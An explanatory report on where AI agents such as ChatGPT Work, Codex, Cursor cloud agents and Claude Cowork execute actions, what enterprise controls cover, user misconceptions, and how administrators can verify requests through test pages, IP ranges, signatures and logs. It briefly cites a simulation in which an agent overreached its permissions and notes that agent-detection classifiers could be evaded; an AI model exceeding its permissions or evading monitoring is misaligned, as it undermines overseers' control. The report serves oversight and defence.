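OpenAI was unusually explicit about the gaps in ChatGPT Atlas, the browser that Wang and colleagues tested. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* said that Atlas didn't send records to the Compliance API or work with companies' security-monitoring and legal-search systems. Atlas had no IP allowlist, no private route for outgoing traffic and no company list of permitted or blocked websites. Neither OpenAI's security certifications nor its usual enterprise commitments on security and compliance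 applied to it.

OpenAI told companies not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data. Yet it made the browser available to every Business workspace by default, while Enterprise customers had to opt in. A small business without a security team was therefore more likely to have access to Atlas without having read the warnings.

The same page had conflicting information about sign-in. One part said Atlas had no specific enforcement for company single sign-on, while the FAQ said the workspace's existing sign-on settings applied. Both might have described the same arrangement, in which Atlas used the workspace's sign-on rules but had none of its own. An administrator would have had to test sign-in to be sure.

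Those instructions are now mostly out of date. OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* help collection still listed the enterprise page after that date. A company that found the page could spend time configuring a discontinued product, or wrongly assume that the replacement had the same gaps.

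At least one gap has narrowed. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes controls that let administrators limit the Codex desktop app to an approved list of websites and restrict uploads and downloads for each site. These controls cover Codex's built-in browser and its use of Chrome through OpenAI's extension. The page doesn't address the logging or certification gaps, so those may remain.

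The browser rules also don't replace limits on Codex's shell commands. According to OpenAI, a list of permitted domains in Codex's managed requirements doesn't give commands network access if their sandbox has it turned off. A website on the browser's approved list may therefore open in the browser but be unreachable from a command. Blocking a website in the browser doesn't necessarily stop a command with network access from opening it.

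Administrators also need to check which policies apply together. Suppose a company's baseline policy blocks uploads to all websites. The marketing team's policy, which is higher in the list, permits extra sites but doesn't set a rule for uploads. If the marketing policy has the setting "Stops after match", Codex skips the baseline for those employees, so the ban on uploads no longer applies to them, although the administrator never turned it off. Their upload setting then comes from any policy above the marketing policy that also applies to them, or from the product's default.

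In June, Codex used only the first group policy that matched an employee and didn't fill in missing settings from later ones. Now more than one policy can apply to the same employee. OpenAI lets administrators preview the result for a particular employee before saving a change, which is safer than relying on memory of the earlier rules.

### A sandbox setting that didn't affect Cursor's cloud agents

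The conflicts and exceptions above show how an administrator could misjudge a setting, but not how many have done so. *Network team allowlist*, an undated thread on Cursor's user forum, gives direct evidence of one such mistake.

The administrator, who posted as Alytrem, wanted to stop the team's cloud agents from sending data to unauthorised destinations. Cursor's default allowlist was too strict because it blocked the team's MCP server, and Alytrem couldn't find where to add exceptions. The first reply pointed to the network controls for Cursor's sandbox. Alytrem tried them without success and suspected that they didn't apply to cloud agents. The person who had recommended them then admitted that they didn't, because cloud agents ran on Cursor's own virtual machines, which `sandbox.json` couldn't configure.

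In this case, the person giving advice was initially wrong about the execution path, and the administrator discovered the mistake by testing. If Alytrem had copied the settings into the file and assumed they worked, it could have held a sensible list of domains that had no effect on the cloud agents.

Alytrem also had trouble setting up the team allowlist mentioned in Cursor's settings. Another reply in the thread pointed to a page where it should have been available. Alytrem's screenshot showed that the team's cloud agents could access any network destination, and selecting the team allowlist option didn't bring up anywhere to enter one. A later reply explained that only Enterprise customers could use the feature and acknowledged that the wording was confusing.

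Members of other teams could set their own network rules, but another participant pointed out that an administrator couldn't stop a colleague from choosing a more permissive setting. This matters to a company trying to prevent data theft, because a personal setting can protect a careful employee but doesn't enforce a rule for the team.

Others in the thread had the same difficulty. One called the missing control a major obstacle to giving cloud agents to a team, and another had looked for it for several minutes before finding the thread through Google. The thread is good evidence that Cursor's interface misled some customers, but not of how common the problem was, because people who configured the product successfully had little reason to post.

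A survey could estimate how common these mistakes are by asking administrators what a particular setting covers and comparing their answers with a test of the setting. Asking whether they feel in control of AI agents would measure their confidence instead. A security vendor's survey would need particular care because the vendor may benefit from making the problem look widespread.

When someone later asked whether Alytrem had managed to configure the allowlist, Alytrem replied that the team had stopped using cloud agents because of the missing control and the price. The team now ran its agents locally, where the sandbox settings suggested in the first reply should apply.

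## What users believe about where an agent runs

An administrator who doubts a setting can read its documentation and test it, as Alytrem did with a Cursor setting. Most users see only the conversation, which can look the same whether the agent is working on their laptop, on the vendor's servers or from stored copies of web pages.

### Paths that the product chooses

Suppose someone using ChatGPT Work on the web asks when a parcel will arrive. ChatGPT might find the tracking number through a connected email app, then open the courier's website in its cloud browser. The user doesn't have to select the app or the browser. OpenAI says ChatGPT "chooses when to use" the cloud browser and may use a connected app or plugin instead.

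By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it opens a new site in the cloud browser, which at least alerts the user that the agent is browsing. The user can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Both settings reduce the prompts, so the user loses that clue. Shlok found that Work also keeps a replayable timeline of what its browser displayed. The timeline helps a user check what the agent did, but it gives little sign of where the browser ran, because a site such as a courier's looks much the same on any computer.

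In the desktop app, ChatGPT can use two more browsers. One is built into the app and stores its own cookies. The other is the user's own Chrome, which ChatGPT can use through an extension. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and local development. A user who says "ChatGPT opened it in the browser" could mean any of three programs on two computers, and each program has different sign-ins.

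Claude also has more than one browser. If an organisation allows both the browser in Claude's desktop app and the Claude in Chrome extension, each member chooses a preferred one. According to Anthropic, when the preferred browser is unavailable, Claude asks before using the other one if the user named a browser. If the user only asked for "a browser", Claude reports that the preferred one is offline and continues with the other.

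Someone might prefer the built-in browser because it keeps Claude out of their personal accounts. If they start a task from a phone while the desktop app is closed, Claude could continue in Chrome, where those accounts are already open. The session needs a connection to the computer, but Anthropic says the desktop app doesn't have to be running. Claude still asks before it acts on a new site, so the user has a chance to stop it, but naming the browser in the request is safer.

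Cowork users who can still run local sessions choose the mode when they start a session. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a clearly named setting, "Run new tasks in the cloud", and a button in the corner of the window labelled "Beta", which doesn't indicate where tasks run. In the newer version of the app, the agent loop always runs in the cloud, but a cloud session can still open files and use Chrome on the laptop.

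Cached retrieval may not be labelled. OpenAI recommends contacting its support staff or the organisation's account team to confirm that a ChatGPT workspace uses offline search. An employee is unlikely to do that in the middle of a task.

### Confusion over ChatGPT Work

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it tried to explain on its help page how the cloud and desktop versions differed. For example, cloud conversations didn't appear in the desktop app, and desktop conversations stayed on the computer. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) quoted this passage and OpenAI's paragraph about Codex, and thought the text read more like a critic's "scathing review" of the app than a guide to using it. Willison (2026) reposted part of it and commented that OpenAI was trying "unsuccessfully" to clarify the product.

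Shlok, who had spent days examining Work, found that desktop tasks could run locally or in the cloud. He wrote that the web and mobile versions differed from the desktop one, adding in brackets "unless you run it in cloud mode?!" The developer Manton Reece also found the split between local and cloud AI confusing, and hoped OpenAI would make it clearer by merging its products. A guide by the software company Zapier warned that two quite different versions of the product had the same name.

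Other complaints from that period are weaker evidence of what users believe about where an agent runs. TidBITS's *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice* described "a massively confusing app replacement", but it was about how OpenAI had rearranged its Mac apps. M.G. Siegler also took a while to work out what ChatGPT Work was, but objected mainly to the interface.

These writers test software often, so less experienced users might well struggle too. But the writers also try more of a product's features than most people do. Someone who only starts Work tasks on a phone needs to remember only that the tasks run in the cloud.

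In *New ChatGPT desktop app stuck on local Ollama model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported trying a local model once in the new desktop app through Ollama, a program that runs language models on a person's own computer. Afterward, the user couldn't find a way back to OpenAI's cloud models, though the same account worked normally on the web. The user wrote that someone new to local AI could easily blame the account, and asked OpenAI to make it clearer where to turn the local connection on and off.

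OpenAI has since made Work's cloud conversations synchronise with the desktop app, so a user can start a task on a phone and continue it on a computer. As a result, a conversation's presence in the desktop app no longer shows that it is local. OpenAI describes a filter that separates Chat conversations from Work ones, but doesn't mention one that separates local work from cloud work. Someone who learned in July that desktop conversations "remain on that computer" could now be wrong about where those conversations run. They could also be wrong about where the conversations are stored, because OpenAI may keep messages from local work in the cloud.

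### What people understand by "local-only processing"

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, studied how privacy and security controls affect people's willingness to confide in a chatbot. They found 344 suitable chatbot apps in Apple's App Store in August and September 2025. They audited 87 of them, stopping when further apps revealed no new kinds of control. They identified nine kinds, including deleting a conversation, opting out of model training, and local-only processing, which they defined as control over whether the AI's computations run on the device or in the cloud.

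They then surveyed 354 adults in the United States who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant imagined talking to a new chatbot about anxiety, depression or a personal relationship. Participants read about four of the nine controls, one at a time, and rated how each would change their willingness to use the chatbot, compared with not having that control.

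Local-only processing had the worst result for willingness. The odds of a higher rating were a quarter as large for local-only processing as for deleting a conversation (odds ratio 0.25). Local-only processing could still have made many people more willing, but by less than deletion did, so the ratio doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot without a local option. Local-only processing also scored below deletion for how protected people felt (0.35) and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be (0.31).

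Only 4% of participants who read about local-only processing had used it in an emotional conversation, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation. About a fifth of those who saw this control (33 of roughly 157) expressed confusion in their written answers about what it meant. The 157 is an estimate based on each participant seeing four of the nine controls.

Some participants had a definite but wrong idea:

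- One thought it was an option to continue the conversation on another device.
- Another thought it would make the chatbot faster.
- A third thought it controlled whether the AI could use knowledge from the cloud.

Another 22 participants expected a chatbot that ran locally to be less capable. This is reasonable, because a phone or laptop usually runs a smaller model than a data centre does. A low rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone misunderstood the control.

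The survey was about emotional support rather than agents that open files or websites, and its participants made hypothetical choices. They were also younger and better educated than the US population. After reading about each control, participants had to pick its correct definition, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two of these checks. This probably removed some of the most confused people, so confusion may be more common among chatbot users than in the survey.

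In the survey, "local" meant that the AI's own computations ran on the device. A local agent's model usually runs elsewhere, so someone who correctly learned what "local" meant for a chatbot might wrongly expect a local agent to keep a confidential file on the laptop.

### What people thought Copilot was doing

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people from the first author's university use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants researched the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend visit to a city, describing their thoughts as they worked.

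Most participants thought of Copilot as a search engine that took their question, searched the web and summarised the results, which was close to how it worked. Copilot also displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it prepared an answer. The researchers suggest that these messages helped shape the participants' beliefs, but the study had no comparison group that didn't see them. The interviewer had also begun each session by asking Copilot for the day's weather, to demonstrate that it had real-time information, so participants had good reason to expect a live search before they started.

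None of the participants asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data. When the interviewer raised the subject, most were unconcerned, apart from a dislike of advertising based on their data. One participant realised only then that asking for halal restaurants could reveal their religion. The lack of questions suggests that few people will see an explanation that is available only on request, although participants had tasks to complete and might wonder about these things at other times.

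The participants also trusted Copilot's citations, often without opening them. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured by a link to a health-service website. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to offer training in talking to distressed people, and "Thyme" was part of an acronym. The participant then began to doubt the claim but still thought it sounded plausible.

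The study had only 20 participants, 17 of them women, with an average age of 25. They used a version of Copilot built on GPT-4, an old model as of late 2026. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason about an unfamiliar AI tool than of how common a particular belief is.

### Guesses about browser agents and confidence about coding agents

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents that operate screens and websites, such as Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Eleven had a master's degree or doctorate, yet many participants had no clear idea of what data their agents collected or shared. One assumed, without evidence, that the agent uploaded data to cloud servers and stored it there. Another said they would never read the documentation because they lacked the time and expertise to judge it.

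The researchers classify some beliefs as mistakes, including the belief that an agent could collect company files from a laptop. That would be wrong for a cloud browser with no link to the laptop, but could be true for an agent that runs on the laptop under the user's account. The researchers don't specify in the published account which agent each participant had in mind, so it's hard to tell how many of these beliefs were wrong.

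Participants lacked a clear idea of how the agents worked and took their own precautions. One used private browsing windows, separate VPNs and separate networks. Another installed the agent in a sandbox, and a third kept it on a home computer. A fourth replaced the names of people and organisations with codes before sharing a document and restored the names afterwards.

People who build software were more confident. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, mostly to find out how they respond when a coding agent asks for permission. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of those interviewed, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none. One interviewee said they understood only the output and "observable things".

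The researchers didn't test anyone's understanding, and they caution that people tend to overrate their own. About 63% of survey respondents sometimes questioned whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Some interviewees did think about location. One considered where their code was going, and another felt more comfortable when the company hosted the model itself.

Beliefs about isolation affected what people allowed. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in such an environment. Both responses are reasonable if the environment is as isolated as they think, but the researchers relied on participants' descriptions and didn't inspect their computers.

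A programmer could easily be wrong about what a sandbox covers. Claude Code, the most common tool among the interviewees, has an optional sandbox that doesn't cover local MCP servers. A programmer who approves a local MCP server's request because "it's all sandboxed" would be relying on a protection that doesn't apply.

### What can go wrong when a user has the wrong path in mind

None of these four studies directly measured what people believe about an agent's execution path. Kwesi and colleagues came closest, but they asked about a chatbot's setting rather than an action that had just happened. The errors below are therefore inferred from how the products work, and the studies don't show how often people make them.

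The precautions that Zhang and colleagues' participants described would have different effects on different paths.

| Precaution | Agent on the user's device | Agent on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Using a VPN | Websites receive the VPN's address if the agent's traffic goes through it | Only the connection to the vendor uses the VPN; websites receive the vendor's address |
| Opening a private browsing window | An agent working in that window starts without the user's usual sign-ins | No effect on sign-ins saved in the cloud browser |
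| Installing the agent in a sandbox | Limits the files and networks that programs in the sandbox can reach | No effect on the vendor's computer |
| Using a separate home computer | Keeps the agent away from files on the work computer | Little effect, and connectors can still reach company documents |
| Replacing names with codes | Keeps those names from the vendor | Keeps those names from the vendor |

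The VPN is probably the easiest of these to misjudge. An employee at home connects to the company's VPN, opens an internal policy page in their browser, and asks Cowork to summarise it. In a cloud session, the request fails because the sandbox is outside the company's network. The employee may think the link is broken and paste the policy into the conversation. If the company made the page internal to keep it from outside services, pasting it defeats that purpose.

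Users can also be misled if they expect their personal VPN to apply to a cloud browser. For example, someone in London might set their VPN to Spain to compare hotel prices there, then give the task to a cloud browser. The hotel's website receives the IP address of the vendor's data centre, so it may display prices for another country. Even if the agent reports those prices accurately, the user may think they are the prices for Spain.

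Believing that an agent runs in the cloud when it runs on the laptop can also cause trouble. Suppose a company is quietly considering buying a competitor. An analyst assumes that a cloud browser will visit the competitor's website, but the agent fetches dozens of pages over the office network. The competitor's log then contains repeated visits from the company's network address, whereas a cloud session would have left the vendor's address.

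Someone who expects a live search may treat a stored page as current. For example, an employee preparing a bid might ask ChatGPT for the deadline and get an answer from a copy of the buyer's page saved before the buyer moved the date forward. Asking again might not help, because the agent may read the same copy. Some of Seymour and colleagues' participants expected the same question to produce the same answer as long as the sources hadn't changed, so they would have found the repeated answer reassuring. Opening the citation would show the new date, but people who trust citations on sight may not open it.

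A user who wrongly assumes that an agent will read a stored copy of a page may reveal a visit they wanted to hide from the website. For example, a phishing email often contains a link with a code unique to the recipient. If an employee asks an agent to check the link and the agent fetches the live page, the request could confirm to the attacker that the email reached someone. A cloud browser would hide the user's network address, but the code would still identify the recipient.

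Users can also be wrong about how to stop an agent. If an agent starts sending reminders to the wrong customers, a user might close the laptop to stop it. Closing the laptop normally stops a local session, but a cloud session can keep sending the reminders through a connector until the user stops the task in the app.

### Evidence for labels, prompts and other remedies

An accurate label could correct some of these beliefs. Kwesi and colleagues recommend replacing "local-only processing" with a description of what it means for the user, such as "Your conversations never leave your device". They didn't test the new wording. It is easier to understand, but it would be false for most local agents, because the model runs on a different computer. A more accurate label for a local session might be "Commands run on this computer. The AI company receives what the agent reads."

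One label for the whole session would be too broad, since its steps can run on different computers. A label beside each action could show which computer it runs on and, for a browser, whose sign-ins it uses. For a stored page, the date of the copy would be the most useful label, but OpenAI says ChatGPT can't always provide that date.

The Copilot interviews give some reason to think that short messages influence users' beliefs, but such messages could also strengthen wrong beliefs. For example, "Searching for vegetarian restaurants" could describe either a live search or a search of stored pages, so users could take it as confirmation of whichever they already assumed. Citations were meant to help people check answers, but many participants took them as a reason not to check. A small "secure cloud" badge might similarly make people less careful without teaching them where their data goes.

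Permission prompts appear at the right moment, but people don't always read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

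Adding a location to every prompt would therefore give people more text to skip. A prompt that appears only when the path changes might work better, because it would be rarer and would concern a decision the user could understand. Claude's switch from the built-in browser to Chrome would be a good place for such a prompt. Claude asks before switching only if the user named a browser, though moving into someone's signed-in accounts has the same consequences whether or not they named one.

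Zhang and colleagues tested a more elaborate remedy called PrivWeb. It uses a small language model on the user's computer to find private details on a web page and remove them before the agent receives the page. It briefly highlights what it finds. For highly sensitive details, such as financial information, it stops the agent until the user allows or refuses access. It hides less sensitive details by default and lets the user change this without interrupting the task.

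In a test with 14 people, researchers compared PrivWeb with a version that gave notice but no control and a version that gave neither. Participants perceived less privacy risk and were more satisfied with PrivWeb, without reporting more mental effort. This is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, but it concerns how safe people felt. In a separate test, PrivWeb's detector was 75.4% accurate on average, so an agent could still receive private details that the detector missed. The published results also don't show whether participants learned from the highlights which company or computer would receive the data.

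Software practitioners asked for records as well as warnings. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted lasting information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been. But 42.1% already reviewed less of the agent's displayed reasoning, or skipped it, because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. A short list of the files, websites and accounts that the agent used would probably get more attention than a full transcript.

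Asking the agent where it runs is a poor substitute for a label, because few people may think to ask and the answer can be wrong. To test whether a label works better, researchers could give people the same task with different labels, then ask which computer opened a page, whose account it used and whether the page was live. Comparing the answers with the product's technical records would measure understanding directly. The researchers could also ask participants to choose whether to upload a confidential file, since a label might improve their answers without changing what they do.

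## How to establish where an action ran

If an agent opens a page on a server that the organisation controls, an administrator can check the server's log for the network address that requested it. This can show where the agent opened the page even if the conversation doesn't, and the administrator doesn't have to rely on the agent or its vendor.

### The unique-page test

The page should be new and have an unguessable address, so that nobody else requests it and no search index has a copy. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied seven browser agents this way. They gave each visitor a separate page with ten random characters in its address, and the server returned an error for every other address. They therefore knew which agent had made each request.

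An administrator can run a smaller version:

1. Set up a public web server and choose a random hostname and path for each test, such as `k7q2.test.example.com/m4x9w1`. The hostname should be unique too, because DNS logs don't contain paths. A wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain, keeps the new name out of the public certificate lists that crawlers watch.
2. Put one random phrase in the page's text, and have a script add a second phrase after the page loads. An agent that reports the second phrase probably used a real browser.
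3. Log the time, source address, hostname, path and request headers. If a delivery network such as Cloudflare sits in front of the server, log the original address that it passes on in a header. Otherwise every visitor appears to come from the delivery network.
4. Open a separate control page from the laptop without the agent. This shows which address the laptop's own requests come from, and whether anything else visits the page afterwards.
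5. Start a new conversation in an empty folder, paste the address and ask for both phrases. Don't send the link by email or chat, because link previews and security scanners may open it.
6. Write down the product, version, plan and session type, and whether the desktop app was open.

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, showed why the control page matters. He asked ChatGPT agent to visit a new page on his site, and it read back the text, including a line that a script had added. His log contained one request from the agent, and just over a minute later Bing's crawler requested the same page. The crawler of Yandex, the Russian search company, requested a second new page, and both crawlers requested a third.

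Willison announced that ChatGPT was leaking web addresses to search engines. A reader asked whether he had turned on Crawler Hints, a Cloudflare feature that notifies search engines when a site's content changes. He had, and he withdrew the claim. If he had also opened a control page without ChatGPT, the same crawlers would probably have visited it.

### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What could mislead |
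|---|---|---|
| A request from the office's address | Something on the company's network made the request | A home laptop on the company VPN can show the same address, and a shared proxy gives every laptop one address |
| A request from the vendor's address | The vendor's servers made the request | The published list may be incomplete or out of date |
| A request with a valid signature | Someone with the vendor's signing key signed it | Someone may have copied and resent an earlier request |
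| A request from any other address | No conclusion without further checks | It could be a home connection, a personal VPN, a web-filtering service or the vendor's hosting company |
| No request, and the agent can't give the phrase | The agent didn't reach the page | The site or a company control may have blocked it |
| No request, but the agent gives the right phrase | The agent read a copy | The copy could be at the provider, in a proxy or in a file on the laptop |

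The control page helps explain unfamiliar addresses. Many companies send web traffic through a filtering service in another firm's data centre, so a request from a laptop can appear to come from a cloud server. If the request for the control page came from the same address as the agent's request, the agent's request probably started on the laptop or elsewhere in the company.

The test shows where one request came from, which may not be where the agent loop runs. For example, a Cowork cloud session can use the browser in the desktop app on an office laptop. The website then receives the office's IP address, even though the loop runs at Anthropic. Repeating the test with the desktop app closed would reveal this, because the session could no longer use that browser.

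An office address also doesn't show whether an agent or an employee opened the page. The administrator knows who ran a planned test, but an investigator reading an old log may not. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tried to distinguish agents from people by recording how visitors used three imitation websites. They ran each agent 1,000 times and recruited 56 students for comparison. Browser details such as fonts and screen size often didn't help, because three of the agents produced the same details on a Mac.

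A classifier using typing, scrolling and mouse movements scored 0.9994 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for browser details alone. For example, some agents pasted text into a form instead of typing it, and all of them scrolled in jumps. The researchers' system detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection found one. But the researchers trained and tested their classifier on the same agents and tasks, and a vendor could make its agent type more like a person. Ordinary server logs also don't contain these movements.

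A request can be missing for an ordinary reason, such as bot protection that blocks cloud browsers. A restrictive robots.txt file on the site could also stop Claude but let ChatGPT through. Anthropic says its bots follow robots.txt rules, including when they fetch a page for a user, while OpenAI says the rules may not apply to visits requested by a user.

To test how an agent uses cached copies, the administrator needs a page with a phrase that changes every day. Crawlers must have had a few weeks to find the page, since a new one has no cached copies. If the agent later gives the phrase from 12 November, it has read a copy made on that day, and the log should show which crawler visited. OpenAI's search crawler identifies itself as OAI-SearchBot and its training crawler as GPTBot. If a site permits both, OpenAI may use one visit for both purposes, so the search copy could come from a visit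 by GPTBot.

### Repeating the test for each tool

A test result applies only to the tool that made the request, so each tool needs its own test page. The administrator should test local and cloud sessions separately.

| Tool | What to ask | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Ask about a phrase on the older page without giving its address | Whether anything requests the page when the agent answers |
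| Fetch | Paste the new address and ask for the phrase | The source address and the program's label |
| Shell | Ask the agent to download the page with `curl` | The source address and a label that begins with "curl" |
| Browser | Name the browser and ask it to open the page | The scripted phrase and any cookies |
| Connector | Ask for a phrase in a test document or from a test MCP server | The source address in that service's log |

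A user-agent string is a label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. It helps identify the tool but may not show which machine the tool ran on. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* captured a local fetch labelled "Claude-User", and Willison (2025) found the same label when he gave Claude's chat product a link. Only the source address can distinguish a Claude Code fetch on a laptop from a fetch on Anthropic's servers.

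Cloud browsers may not have a distinctive label. The request that Willison logged from ChatGPT agent had the label of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, although another header listed the platform as Linux. Anthropic says the browsers it hosts use the label "Claude-Agent", which is different from the labels of its crawlers and fetchers.

A cookie can help distinguish browsers on the same laptop. Before the test, the employee opens another page on the test site in their usual Chrome, and the site sets a harmless cookie. If the agent's request includes that cookie, the agent probably used that browser. Claude's built-in browser can import cookies from Chrome, so this check is reliable only if import is off or the cookie is set after the last import. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says this browser is also available to tasks on the web or a phone while the desktop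 app is online, so a task started on a train could open the test page from a computer in the office.

An agent may also use a different tool from the one the administrator meant to test. Coding agents often replace a fetch with a shell command, which can move the request from the provider's servers to the laptop. If a "fetch" test produces a request labelled "curl", the agent used the shell, so the result applies to the shell rather than the fetch tool.

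### Published address ranges

The administrator can recognise a vendor's address by comparing it with the vendor's published list. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two IPv4 ranges for outbound requests, `160.79.104.0/21` and `153.61.208.0/20`. The number after the slash is how many of the address's 32 bits are fixed, so the ranges contain 2¹¹ (2,048) and 2¹² (4,096) addresses. Anthropic separately lists the addresses that receive traffic, and some of those are outside both outbound ranges, so comparing a website's log with that list could give the wrong answer.

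OpenAI publishes separate files of IP address ranges for different products and crawlers. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a matching address identifies only OpenAI's network, not a user or workspace. Anthropic's addresses have the same limitation. Its services share a range, and customers can't get addresses of their own, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements*.

In the unique-page test, the random address ties a visit to the tester's conversation, because only that conversation contained it. A log from the company's public website doesn't show which conversation led to a visit. A visit from OpenAI's network at 14:03 could have been prompted by an employee, a customer or a competitor, even if an employee was using ChatGPT at that time.

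The lists can also omit addresses already in use. In mid-2026, msandersfresha (2026), in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, reported connector requests from seven addresses missing from OpenAI's file of June 24. Another participant listed eleven ranges whose traffic had OpenAI's usual connector label. OpenAI's refreshed file of July 8 covered all of them. Before then, an administrator who relied on the file would have wrongly concluded that those requests weren't from OpenAI.

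A later reply in the thread described the ranges as "best effort" and strongly recommended mutual TLS, where both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. A company can use mutual TLS to confirm that ChatGPT is calling its connector, but it still needs a user sign-in to find out whose request it is.

Anthropic's outbound addresses can change, although Anthropic says it will give notice. IsDown's *Connection failures for organizations restricting GitHub access by IP address* (2026) summarises an incident in May when an infrastructure change mistakenly altered them for about 18 hours. Anthropic has also retired five older addresses. An investigator should compare a request's source address with Anthropic's list from the day the request arrived, so the company that received it has to save dated copies.

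### How Web Bot Auth identifies an agent

A signature can identify a vendor without relying on its network addresses. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser signs its requests using Web Bot Auth. This method adapts RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing web requests, to automated traffic. Meunier and Major (2026) describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Their September text is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and may still change.

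The request in Willison's log shows how it works:

1. OpenAI has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes in a directory on `chatgpt.com`.
2. Before the browser sends a request, OpenAI's system selects the parts to sign. In Willison's example these were the site's name, the path, the method (such as GET) and the name of the signer. The system added a creation time, an expiry time one hour later, the key's identifier and a nonce, a random value meant for one use.
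3. The system signs this information with the private key. The request then carries three extra headers: `Signature` contains the signature, `Signature-Input` lists what it covers, and `Signature-Agent` names `chatgpt.com`.
4. The website gets the directory from `chatgpt.com` over an encrypted connection, unless it has a saved copy, and finds the public key with the matching identifier.
5. The website reconstructs the signed information from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If someone has changed the path, or signed with a different key, the check fails.

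In step 4, the website must check that the key belongs to the named domain. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on their own domain, sign a request with it and name `chatgpt.com` as the signer. A website that searched all its saved keys by identifier would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. The header alone doesn't prove who sent the request, since anyone can put `chatgpt.com` in it.

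A valid signature proves that someone signed those parts of the request with the private key matching a public key published by `chatgpt.com`. If OpenAI has kept the private key secret, this is strong evidence that the request came from its system. The signature doesn't identify the user, workspace or machine, or show that the request was harmless or authorised by the user.

Anyone with a copy of Willison's request could have resent it to the same page within the hour, unless the website rejected the repeated nonce. A signature that covers only the site's name is easier to misuse, because a copy works with any path, method or content on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

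An unsigned request is not evidence of a human visitor or a local agent. Most web requests have no signature, and many agents don't sign theirs. A proxy in front of the website may also remove the signature headers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* tells site owners to check for this when the browser is blocked. If the website can't retrieve the key directory, it can't verify the request.

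A checking program can also reject a genuine signature because the format has changed. OpenAI's instructions show `Signature-Agent` as text without a label, as in an earlier version of the protocol. The current draft requires signers to add a label but lets websites accept or reject the old form. A program that accepts only the new form would fail to verify the request OpenAI describes.

Cloudflare, Akamai and some other delivery and security services check these signatures automatically, but they can use different names for the same agent. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser appears as "ChatGPT Agent" in Akamai and under "ChatGPT Operator" in Cloudflare's rule menu. A signature can also belong to a supplier rather than the agent's maker. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists Browserbase, which hosts browsers for other companies' agents, in the company's first group of signed agents.

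### Which records cover which paths

The administrator can also search every other log for the unique hostname and path. A log that should contain the request but doesn't may be faulty.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Device and endpoint logs | Programs, files and connections on the laptop | Cloud sessions, provider-side search, connector calls from the vendor, and usually commands inside Cowork's virtual machine |
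| DNS and proxy logs | Sites that the company's devices contact, and full addresses if the proxy decrypts traffic | Requests that start at the vendor, and laptop traffic that doesn't use these services |
| Vendor's compliance interface | Conversations and agent activity in the vendor's system | Work outside that system, and any details the vendor doesn't export |
| OpenTelemetry export | Sessions, errors and, if the administrator allows it, prompts and tool inputs | Products that don't export, and other programs on the laptop |
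| Log of the website, file store or MCP server | Requests that reached that service | Searches and reads of cached copies |

Comparing the test website's log with the company's own logs can show more than either alone. If the website received a request from the office's address but the company's proxy has no record of the hostname, the request bypassed the proxy, as Claude Desktop's requests can under some configurations. If the request came from a vendor's address and the company's DNS, proxy and device logs have no trace of it, it almost certainly started at the vendor. The administrator should first check that the control page appears in those logs and that all the clocks agree.

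Anthropic's Compliance API is the most useful central record for Cowork's cloud sessions. It presumably has no conversations from deployments where another company supplies the model, since those never reach Anthropic. OpenAI's April 2026 event list for workspace agents left out individual web pages, so a search for the test page's address could find nothing even if the agent had opened the page.

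OpenTelemetry records can also be sparse because some details are left out by default. According to Anthropic's documentation as of July 2026, the export from the version of Claude Desktop that uses another company's model service includes event names, durations, error details and token counts by default, but not message content. To find which page the agent requested, an administrator has to turn on `toolDetails`, which adds tool inputs such as search queries. Another category, `toolContent`, adds what the tools returned. Both can copy private data into the log.

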